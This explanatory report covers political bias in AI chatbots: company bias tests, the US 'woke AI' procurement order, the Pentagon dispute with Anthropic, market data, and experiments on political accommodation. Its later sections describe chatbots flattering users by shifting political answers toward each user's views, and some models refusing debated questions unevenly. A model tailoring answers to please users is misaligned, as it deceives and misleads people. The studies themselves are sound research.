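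ChatGPT answers all 500 or so questions, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers for five kinds of bias. Take the question about an invasion. ChatGPT would lose points for any of these:

- putting "invaded" in scare quotes, which dismisses the user's view (user invalidation)
- adopting the user's alarm and adding to it (user escalation)
- giving an opinion on border policy as its own (personal political expression)
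- covering only the humanitarian case or only the security case (asymmetric coverage)
- declining to discuss the subject without a reason that the Model Spec accepts (political refusal)

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's older models had worst-case scores of 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the company says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Even the model answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so the scale has no obvious pass mark. The bias was mostly personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation, while political refusals were rare. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this result, which fits the left lean that outside researchers have found.

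The company also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that under 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. It gave Fox News this figure in reply to xAI's claims, but the figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers, because the total includes recipes, homework and computer code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. Even a rate under 0.01% could mean up to 100,000 biased answers in every billion.

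### Anthropic's test

Anthropic released a different test the following month. According to Harvey (2025), writing for the technology site eWeek, it has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair makes the same request from opposite sides. One prompt may ask the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens health care, and the other that the Act weakens it. A Claude model then grades the answers on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether both requests got equally detailed and engaged help, so three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The other two are how often an answer acknowledges opposing views and how often the model refuses.

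| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not given |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not given |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Harvey calls the top four basically a statistical tie. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, the Claude models refused 3% to 5% of the time, and Grok 4 almost never refused. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, so the newer models scored about the same.

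The two columns measure different things. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on the first and 28% on the second, because a model that writes two equally one-sided essays counts as perfectly even-handed. Writing a one-sided essay is reasonable when the user has asked for one. But a model can help both sides equally on request and still lean left or right when nobody has specified a side, so Grok 4's 96% doesn't conflict with the independent tests that put Grok to the right of its rivals.

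### What a company's own test cannot show

Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated topics, while Anthropic found a refusal rate of 9%, the highest of the six models it tested. Both figures may be right, since the companies used different prompts, but a customer who saw only one of them would get the wrong impression of how often the model refuses.

Claude's refusal rate also varies between tests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 refused at most about 5% of requests, but the model mostly declined to answer when Brookings gave it political quizzes. This is probably because Anthropic asked for arguments and analysis, which Claude provides, while Brookings asked for Claude's own opinions, which Anthropic has told it not to share.

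The choice of grader also affects the result. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and Claude differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree. Claude failed such pairs because the other answer gave its side real help. Claude's reading seems better, but Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on the judgement of a competitor's model. Neither grader's scores show how the public would rate the answers, and public ratings often differ from those of AI judges.

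Both tests also leave out much of what users encounter. Anthropic's test covers only US politics and single exchanges (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025), so it would miss a model that drifts toward the user's views over a long conversation. OpenAI's test excludes web search, though search results seem to have driven many of Grok's Republican picks in the midterm experiment. OpenAI began with US English and says early results suggest the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere.

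OpenAI also says that it built the test both to measure its models and to train them. That is a sensible way to fix a fault, but scores can then improve faster on the tested topics than on others. Outsiders can check for this gap more easily with Anthropic's test, because Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, while OpenAI published examples and a simplified version of its instructions.

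Neutrality is therefore a brand as well as an engineering goal. Anthropic ranked its product against named competitors, and OpenAI used its test result to answer a rival's advertising. A company can sincerely want balanced answers and still choose a measure on which it scores well. Claims of neutrality are at least easier to challenge than claims to be "non-woke", because they come with numbers. Neutral branding also makes political refusals look bad, because both companies' tests track them and OpenAI's counts them as a form of bias.

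### The order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which gives companies a financial reason to claim neutrality. It applies to what agencies buy and does not restrict what companies sell to the public. It sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, calls for historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and for acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, calls for nonpartisan tools that do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas".

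The order's example of bias comes from one side of American politics. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the order names diversity, equity and inclusion among the agendas the government will not pay for. Axios objected that the order in effect uses the government's own positions to define political bias.

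The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order that December. The word "woke" appears in its guidance only when it cites the order's title, and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compared the result to the way the government treats high-risk contracts. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

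- the acceptable use policy, which separates permitted from forbidden uses
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes training, known risks and test scores
- guides that help staff use the product properly
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about system prompts, safety filters, foreign training and the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example, the method Anthropic had published a month earlier. A good score on a company's own test can help it sell to the government. Agencies must make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

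The guidance does not set a pass mark or a standard test, and it does not define ideological dogma. Its rule on hidden bias is also hard to apply. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to the user. Gab could argue that Arya meets this condition because its politics are plain from Gab's advertising. But the preceding sentence in the guidance requires a neutral, nonpartisan tool, which Arya is not meant to be, so a contracting officer would have to decide which sentence matters more.

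Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that lobbies for stricter AI procurement, finds the guidance too weak. Hickok's main complaint in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) is that vendors assess themselves. The guidance does not require independent evaluation of language models, though an earlier memo on AI purchasing did, and it sets no minimum level of detail for the documents. Users' complaints about biased answers usually go to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them.

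Existing contracts are another gap. Agencies should add the new terms to them "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending a contract. xAI signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency, so without an earlier amendment the new terms might not apply to Grok until about March 2027. A coalition that includes Hickok's group has argued that buying Grok violates the order, citing Grok's conspiratorial answers about South Africa and the Holocaust. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that the penalties for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". As of March 2026, Hickok had seen no sign of any penalties, and Grok was still available on the military's AI platform.

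The rules have become somewhat firmer since then. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy sent its contracting officers detailed instructions. The instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), require vendors to submit a plan for testing and reducing bias and to support independent testing, which partly answers Hickok's main complaint. A mandatory clause also binds subcontractors. The instructions took effect immediately, but they don't set a pass mark for the tests. They cover only contracts in which AI is a predominant function, and they exclude the management contracts under which outside organizations run the national laboratories.

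The budget office's guidance expires on December 11, 2027, unless its director extends it. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. The exemption could matter a great deal for military contracts, which are among the ones companies most want.

### Officials' charges and the companies' replies

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar when the order came out, said it was aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion. He also accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology and of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favour it over competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that there had been "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" and that the company and the administration both wanted AI that benefits Americans and keeps the country in the lead.

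Anthropic published its test during this dispute, but it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before the order. Roytburg's article originally got this wrong and was later corrected. The political pressure therefore can't explain why the work began, though it may explain why Anthropic advertised it so prominently.

Roytburg gives three reasons for the attacks on Anthropic: its warnings about AI safety, its Democratic-leaning investors and its decision to restrict some law-enforcement uses. Two of these concern precautions against harm, and none concerns what Claude tells users about abortion or taxes, so a high even-handedness score does not address such complaints. Around the time of Grok 4.20's release, Trump said he planned to order a federal ban on Anthropic's AI because the company had refused Pentagon demands, according to a headline alongside Miller's report.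 If officials call a company's limits on dangerous uses "liberal" or "woke", the company can satisfy them only by changing those limits.

Grok's supporters have used its politics to promote it to the US government. Katie Miller, a former adviser to the government's cost-cutting office DOGE, wrote after the comparison on Iran that it was clear which AI the military should be using. Her recommendation is hard to reconcile with the order's neutrality principle, since Grok had simply endorsed the president's decision.

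### Political promises and harm safeguards

OpenAI's bias test penalizes a political refusal only if the Model Spec offers no valid justification for it, so the test preserves the Spec's distinction between political refusals and harm refusals. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI meant the section "Stay in bounds" to cover every reason the model should have for refusing a request. Under that version, refusing for any other reason was a mistake, even on a controversial topic. The company can therefore improve its bias score without changing its harm refusals, provided that the grader can distinguish the two kinds of refusal.

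Anthropic goes further and publishes results for both even-handedness and safety. Its April 2026 update on elections reports even-handedness scores and a separate test of 300 harmful requests, such as requests for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. A model would fail half the test by refusing everything or by refusing nothing. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations with people running influence operations, the rates were lower, at 94% and 90%. These tests cover only election-related harm, but within that area they give no sign that Anthropic achieved neutrality by letting harmful requests through.

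The federal guidance deals less directly with harm safeguards. Vendors must hand over their acceptable use policy, and the cards usually list risks and precautions, but the guidance doesn't require a model to refuse anything dangerous. Agencies may inspect safety filters, among other things, for signs of bias. This is reasonable, since a filter can hide political choices. It could also give a nervous vendor a reason to use fewer filters so that it has less to explain, although none of the documents encourages this.

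Agencies depend heavily on the guardrails that vendors supply. The government has said that its shared AI platform, USAI.gov, has no "guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers", a statement that Hickok cites with alarm. If a vendor on the platform changed its model to refuse fewer harmful requests, federal users would get the looser model too, unless the vendor kept a stricter version for them.

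xAI's promise of "unfiltered" answers is as vague as its earlier one about "spicy questions". The spokesperson was talking about politics, but a customer who reads the word literally would expect Grok to have no filters at all.

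## Whether users choose a chatbot by its politics

A conservative who wants to ask a chatbot about gun control could have three political reasons for preferring one product to another. They may want answers they agree with, which favours a chatbot with a conservative lean. They may want answers that seem fair, which favours one that sets out both sides. Or they may care more about the company than the answers, and choose a product to support or avoid a company because of how it behaves. A company benefits from giving its chatbot a political lean only when users choose for the first reason. It can win or lose customers for the third reason without changing its chatbot's answers.

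### Answers that users agree with

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), which let nearly 300 American adults choose between two chatbots for checking political headlines. Both ran on the same OpenAI model. One searched left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. The menu listed outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but didn't label either chatbot liberal or conservative. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

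So people sort themselves politically when the news sources are the only difference they can see. But the experiment had no neutral option and no differences in price or quality. More than a third of conservatives picked the left chatbot. Some of them may have thought The Guardian more reliable than Breitbart and chosen on quality.

A chatbot's politics mattered much less once people were using it. In a companion experiment, 412 people used both chatbots in turn. When the chatbot's verdict was correct, trust in true headlines rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale and trust in false ones fell by 0.78. Whether the chatbot shared the user's politics made little difference. People may have no strong reason to leave a chatbot that doesn't share their politics, even if they would prefer one that does.

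Users of X face the same choice in the real world, because they can tag either Grok or Perplexity under a post to ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1.67 million such requests from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. In a separate survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the two parties' supporters responded differently to Grok's fact checks when they knew that Grok had written them. Perplexity's name had no such effect. Some of the sorting on X therefore seems to be a reaction to Grok's brand, regardless of what its answers say. The sorting also concerns an unusually political use of chatbots, fact-checking, which made up only 7.6% of interactions with the two bots.

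Surveys of the wider market show hardly any sorting by party. EMI Research Solutions found that 56% of Republicans had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days, compared with 51% of Democrats and 49% of independents, and that the overall ranking of chatbots was the same across parties. Raters and reporters have repeatedly found OpenAI's models among the most left-leaning, so if many Republicans were avoiding liberal answers, they should be less likely than Democrats to use ChatGPT. Republicans are not avoiding chatbots altogether, either. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use them.

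One likely reason is that most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot, so they would seldom see a change in its politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 3.3% to 3.9% of conversations in two public chat collections as political. Even in those, nearly 90% of users' messages were requests for information, writing help or work on a document, and only a minority involved opinion or argument. The collections aren't representative samples of users, though, and someone who asks about politics once a month could still care a great deal about the answer.

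### Answers that seem fair

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's experiment with neutral instructions is the best available test of demand for fairness, because it changed how the answers sounded but not the models. The Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived slant fell most clearly among Republicans and that users said they were more satisfied. But Republicans' interest in using the models rose only modestly, and the researchers don't report a separate increase among Democrats.

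Even that modest increase may overstate what a company would gain. The participants had just spent several minutes judging political bias, so it was more on their minds than it would be for someone who opens an app to fix a spreadsheet. They also reported an intention without having to act on it.

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot built to help voters compare parties, supports the same conclusion. The odds that a participant saw bias in the chatbot rose by about a third with each step to the right on the political scale. Perceived bias ought to matter most in a tool made entirely for politics, but willingness to use the chatbot again fell only slightly, by about 11% in the odds per step, and this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

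Gemini gave both sides far more often than its rivals in the Washington Post's test, and it gained users in 2026, but those gains don't prove that neutrality attracts users. Google can reach people through products they already have, and Gemini's users behave as though they had settled on a convenient default, as the surveys below show. A reputation for slant also doesn't seem to have hurt ChatGPT's reputation for accuracy. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, a report on YouGov polling, consumers rate ChatGPT and Gemini as the two most accurate AI platforms.

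### Market shares, tasks and habits

The most complete data on the American market come from Zou (2026), *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, a survey of 1,999 people who use AI assistants. Zou asked respondents which assistant they use for each of six kinds of task and counted the one that handles most of their tasks as their primary assistant. ChatGPT was the primary assistant for 58% of respondents and Gemini for 25%.

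Other sources give quite different figures. Pearl (2026) reported in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* that Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, put ChatGPT's market share at 46.4% on May 31, 2026, its lowest yet. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) counts everyone who ever uses a chatbot, while Ipsos (2026) asked about use in the past week.

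| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary assistant, US users, June 2026 (Zou) | 58% | 25% | 7% |
| Used in the past month, US users, June 2026 (Zou) | 86% | 77% | 34% |
| Preferred tool, US users, July 2026 (EMARKETER) | 34% | 18% | not given |
| Sensor Tower market share, May 31, 2026 (Pearl) | 46% | 28% | 10% |
| Ever use, all US adults, February 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 44% | 24% | 6% |
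| Used in the past week, all US adults, March 2026 (Ipsos) | 31% | 21% | 3% |

Much of the disagreement comes from who is in the sample. Pew's 44% is a share of all adults, about half of whom don't use chatbots. Among those who do, roughly nine in ten use ChatGPT, which is close to Zou's 86%.

The other big difference is how each source counts people who use several chatbots. The monthly figures for the eight assistants in Zou's survey add up to 292%, so the average user used about three of them that month. ChatGPT's share would be 29% if each of those uses counted equally, but it is 58% when each person counts once, for their primary assistant. Sensor Tower divides up a total, so someone with three apps presumably counts towards all three, which would put its figure between 29% and 58%.

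Zou's survey doesn't break down users by party, but it does show other factors that drive their choice of chatbot. Claude is the primary assistant for 7% of users overall and for 33% of those who use AI for coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%. Copilot's share is about twice as high for work tasks as for personal ones, and only 28% of its paying users bought the plan themselves. The rest got it through an employer or school, so their politics have little effect on the choice.

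Habit also affects which chatbot people use, and a chatbot is harder to leave once it has stored a user's history, preferences and files. Four in five people in Zou's survey had tried a second assistant, but only 43% used different assistants for different tasks. Gemini's users were the least likely to do so, at 38%.

Enthusiasts are more likely to use several chatbots. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people from technology forums and professional networks in late 2025 and found that 82% used two or more. Using several chatbots makes political preferences harder to see in the market figures. Someone could use ChatGPT for work and open Grok only to argue about immigration, and a count of primary assistants would include only ChatGPT. Companies also have less at stake, because users can satisfy a political preference without cancelling anything.

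Awan and colleagues also asked what had drawn people to each chatbot, and content policy was the attraction that set Grok apart. This is the closest thing to evidence that some users pick a chatbot for having fewer restrictions. However, the survey combined "censorship" and content policy in a single item, so a user tired of evasive answers about immigration and one who wanted sexual images of real people could both have given it the highest rating. The result would be unreliable even with a better question, because only 35 people in the main sample used Grok.

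### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 a dispute over military AI tested the third kind of demand, for a company whose conduct users approve of. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline in late February to allow the military broader use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It lost the contract on February 27, shortly after Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company", according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI then announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Claude's and ChatGPT's answers had not changed, so any political reaction was to the companies.

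Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published Sensor Tower's estimates of users' initial reaction over the following days. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when the app reached the top of Apple's US chart. On Monday, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's US uninstalls nearly quadrupled on Saturday and averaged three times the previous month's level over the next few days. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% in a day.

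These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying numbers, since uninstalls can quadruple and still involve a tiny share of users. Actual use changed less. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but were still only 2% below the previous week. Visits to its website fell more and were 17% below the week before. Its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. When Ipsos asked Americans in the first week of March what they had used in the past seven days, 31% said ChatGPT and 3% said Claude.

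QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott OpenAI, said in early March that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. That figure included people who had shared a message or signed up on the website, as well as those who had cancelled a subscription (Euronews, 2026). By June the campaign claimed 4 million. Even if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, they would make up about 0.4% of its billion monthly users.

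Claude was also rising before the dispute came to a head. According to Lee's figures, it ranked 124th on Apple's US chart on January 28 and somewhere in the twenties on February 22. Climbing from there to first place takes far more downloads than the earlier climb did, so the dispute clearly mattered. Pearl lists other problems OpenAI was having, including the arrival of ads in ChatGPT and an Anthropic Super Bowl commercial mocking them.

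Politics explains ChatGPT's loss of market share even less well. Digiday cites data from Apptopia, another app-tracking firm, showing that ChatGPT's share of the seven leading US chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while Gemini's rose from 13% to 25%. Nearly all of that period came before OpenAI's deal. In YouGov's polling, the share of users who prefer ChatGPT fell by 5.9 points between February and July 2026, while Gemini gained 6.8 points and Copilot 3. Google had no part in the dispute. If people had been leaving ChatGPT mainly over the Pentagon deal, Claude should have gained the most.

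Claude's share kept growing and reached 10.3% by the end of May. Its monthly users were up 640% on a year earlier, compared with 62% for ChatGPT. Coding probably accounts for a good part of this growth, since Claude's users lean heavily towards it. Lee also mentions a new feature for importing memories into Claude, which would have made it easier for angry ChatGPT users to move and stay.

It is also unclear whether people who switched over the dispute did so for partisan reasons, since someone can oppose mass surveillance without having strong feelings about either party. In a February 25 poll by the technology think tank ITIF (2026), 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, including for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a poll two weeks later, described in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and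 Military Use*, voters chose between Anthropic and Hegseth, and 78% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic.

The partisan gap was 15 points on the principle and 64 points on the named parties. The two polls used different questions and samples, but wording alone can't explain such a large difference. Much of the partisanship seems to have come from who was on each side, and from Trump's attack on Anthropic between the two polls. Most people who switched to Claude in protest were therefore probably on the left or in the middle, though neither poll tracked which apps people moved to.

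Anthropic gained users after refusing to loosen its limits on military use, and OpenAI lost some after taking a deal that many people believed had looser limits. The protest shows that a political reaction among users can push a company towards keeping its safeguards, but not that consumers want stricter refusals in the chatbots they use, because the limits didn't apply to ordinary users' requests.

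### How large the political segment could be

Probably 1% or 2% of chatbot users in the United States have a politically branded chatbot as their main one and chose it for its politics. This is a rough estimate, because none of these sources directly measures how many people choose a chatbot by its politics. It is based on Grok, the only chatbot in Zou's survey whose maker markets it on its politics, which is the primary assistant of about 2% of users. Some of them surely chose it because it is built into X or because they like its style. Gab's and Truth Social's chatbots are too small to appear in any of these surveys.

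People who left ChatGPT over OpenAI's conduct would add to that share. If the whole 5.9-point fall in YouGov's polling were a reaction to the Pentagon deal, the political segment would be about 8% of users. That figure is far too high, given how many of the gains went to Gemini and Copilot. But the net fall could understate how many people left for political reasons, since some Republicans may have taken up ChatGPT while Democrats were leaving it. A total of 2% to 4% seems more plausible, although this is a judgement and the data would allow somewhat more. Most of the people above the first 2% would be reacting to OpenAI's conduct rather than looking for slanted answers.

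This range leaves out people who want neutrality, because the data don't distinguish someone who chose Gemini for its balance from someone who found it on their phone. Zou had participants choose between imaginary subscription plans with different prices and privacy terms, and calculated from their choices that avoiding human review of their conversations was worth $11.20 a month to them. Adding political lean to the plans' features could fill this gap by estimating what it is worth to users, but no published experiment seems to have done this.

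The range applies to the market in mid-2026, when chatbots differed in quality, price and convenience as well as politics. He and colleagues removed those other differences, and most of their participants then chose along political lines. If rival chatbots become equally good and equally easy to reach, many more users could choose by politics than do now.

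## Chatbots that adjust their politics to each user

A company that wants both conservative and liberal customers can sell one chatbot that uses accommodation, which means shifting an answer toward the views a user has revealed. The chatbot gives different answers about the law to someone who has just called abortion murder and someone who has just complained about abortion bans. Neither user sees the other's conversation, so the product doesn't look partisan to either of them. The company may not know this is happening, because ordinary training can produce accommodation without anyone asking for it.

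### How accommodation arises

Accommodation is a political form of the flattery that chatbots learn from human ratings. If raters complain about taxes, ask about the budget and usually prefer the answer that accepts their complaint, the chatbot learns to agree with whatever the user seems to think, without anyone writing a rule about taxes. Timoneda adds that training harder for high ratings eventually makes answers worse by the standard the ratings are meant to measure. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbot design, also blames training that aims to keep users engaged.

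In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it often echoed users' assumptions and moods instead of challenging them. OpenAI quickly withdrew the update and said it would rely less on short-term feedback and on guesses about what users want. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Andrew Hall treats the episode as a warning about politics, since people who ask political questions may be ambivalent, angry or just testing the model.

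Chatbots still differ in how much they flatter users about politics. Timoneda explains this by the drawbacks each kind of response has for the developer. Critics can quote a direct answer on abortion as the company's position. Agreeing with each user largely avoids this, but the chatbot then tells different users different things, which may look like manipulation once somebody notices. Refusing to answer avoids both problems but makes the product less useful. These drawbacks don't matter for trivial questions such as pizza toppings, and on climate change developers can defend a firm answer with scientific evidence. Contested questions are harder, and the drawbacks vary by company. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gets more scrutiny than a niche one, and a Chinese developer faces different rules from an American one.

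The theory predicts how a chatbot will treat each political side only if its company has announced an aim. It predicts that Grok will favour conservatives and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models will treat both sides alike. It also predicts that unequal treatment will last longest where users can't see it, as with refusals, since a user who is refused can't tell that another user got an answer.

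### Timoneda's experiment

Timoneda tested these predictions in 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 4, an open Google model separate from the Gemini app. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. In most conversations, the scripted user first revealed a randomly assigned identity over seven messages. On abortion, the strongly conservative user wanted a ban with no exceptions, and the strongly liberal user wanted abortion to be "legal, full stop". Neither named a party. The user then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer.

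Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored each position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Both were also among the systems being tested, but the main results held under either judge alone. The table shows how often each system took a position with the two most extreme users, and the average score of those positions.

| System | Answered strong liberals | Answered strong conservatives | Position given to strong liberals | Position given to strong conservatives |
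|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 8.40 | 4.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31% | 9% | 8.35 | 6.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26% | 16% | 8.21 | 0.09 |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 14% | 4.05 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 35% | not given | not given |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | none | none |

GPT answered nearly everyone and shifted its answers toward the user's politics. When it knew nothing about the user, its first answer averaged 6.79, which is on the liberal side. From that baseline, it moved about 1.6 points for strong liberals and 2.0 for strong conservatives. Because it started on the liberal side, strong liberals got answers close to their own view, while strong conservatives got a compromise.

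Grok accommodated only conservatives. It refused 85% of the time overall, but when it answered strong conservatives, it almost always endorsed a near-total ban on abortion. Its answers to strong liberals leaned slightly toward restrictions, and earlier in the conversation it had also argued to them that abortion needed restrictions. This fits xAI's political brand, although the figure for strong conservatives rests on only about twenty answers.

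Claude refused 97% of the time with everyone except strong conservatives. Its answers to them were moderate on average, with some leaning each way, so it engaged these users more without reliably agreeing with them. The script may partly explain this, because the strong conservative demanded an abortion ban with no exceptions, and a demand that absolute may invite a correction. All of Claude's replies to that demand argued for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. Even so, Claude treated users unequally by their politics, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise of even-handedness.

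Gemma refused all 900 times, but its answers about pineapple on pizza differed by more than seven points out of ten between users who hated it and users who loved it. All six systems matched their answers on pizza to the user's taste, so their restraint on abortion must come from how developers trained them or set them up.

A refusal can also come too late to keep a chatbot neutral. DeepSeek and Mistral refused about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but both had taken sides earlier in the conversation. DeepSeek's replies to the user's closing statement averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

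A chatbot's behaviour on one topic didn't reliably predict its behaviour on another. On Catalan independence, Claude refused almost everyone equally. DeepSeek answered most users, and its answers ranged from 1.74 for strong supporters of Spanish unity to 9.81 for strong supporters of independence. Grok answered 56% of the questions from strong supporters of unity and 5% of those from strong supporters of independence.

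Grok also seemed to carry a user's politics over to a new subject. After the abortion questions, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns. When Grok took a position, it answered strong opponents of abortion with a bare "Yes" 35% of the time, and it never gave that answer to supporters of abortion rights. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the statistical result holds under only one of the two judges and the gun question came right after Grok had been asked to guess the user's politics.

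These results come from developer interfaces and locally run models, so the ChatGPT and Grok apps may behave differently.

### What an average score hides

A test of a chatbot's average political lean can't distinguish neutral answers from answers tailored to each user's politics. For example, one chatbot might refuse every question about abortion, a second might give everyone the same balanced view, and a third might tell liberals that abortion should always be legal and conservatives that it never should. Many tests count a refusal as 5, the neutral score, so all three would average 5, although the third never gives anyone a neutral answer.

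The way refusals are counted also changes the results for real systems. Each step along Timoneda's five-step scale of user identity moved DeepSeek's answers on abortion by 1.53 points, but by only 0.36 when refusals count as 5. Counting refusals this way also lowers Claude's figure from 0.30 to 0.02. GPT's figure barely changes because it seldom refuses.

Averages can also hide a change between versions. Timoneda had run the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026. When Grok 3 took a position, it accommodated both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 had stopped accommodating strong liberals, averaging 4.4 with them and 0.8 with strong conservatives. (These figures use a single judge, so they differ slightly from the table.) Grok 4.3 also answered conservatives more often than Grok 3 had. But with refusals counted as 5,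 the overall average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a customer comparing lean scores would have seen almost no difference.

The change matches Musk's stated politics, but Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended it or it was a side effect of other training. Some of the Grok 3 averages are also based on very few answers, and the average for strong conservatives is based on only two.

### When users state their party

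Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested a more direct signal, in which the user states their politics. They gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, and compared the models' answers with those of real supporters of each party. With no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. An introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85% and 93%.

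Törnberg and Schimmel report that answers shifted eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive. They measured this by Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution of answers has to move to match another. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers moved 0.081 for the conservative and 0.010 for the progressive. The gap is smaller in the simple shares, which shifted by 28 to 62 percentage points for the conservative and 10 to 17 for the progressive.

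Much of the difference arises because a model that already answers like a Democrat can't move much further left. The models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right for the conservative user. The wording probably adds to the effect, because a model could read "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this reading almost certainly plays some part. In Timoneda's experiment, where users revealed their views gradually, GPT's shifts were much closer to equal in both directions.

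Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that ordinary tests of political lean partly measure how much models flatter the tester. When asked what answer the person asking wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time, even when that person hadn't been introduced. When asked who that person probably was, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. This is a good reason to distrust the exact size of a lean score, but not the existence of the lean. Introducing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers right by less than a tenth as much as introducing a conservative Republican did.

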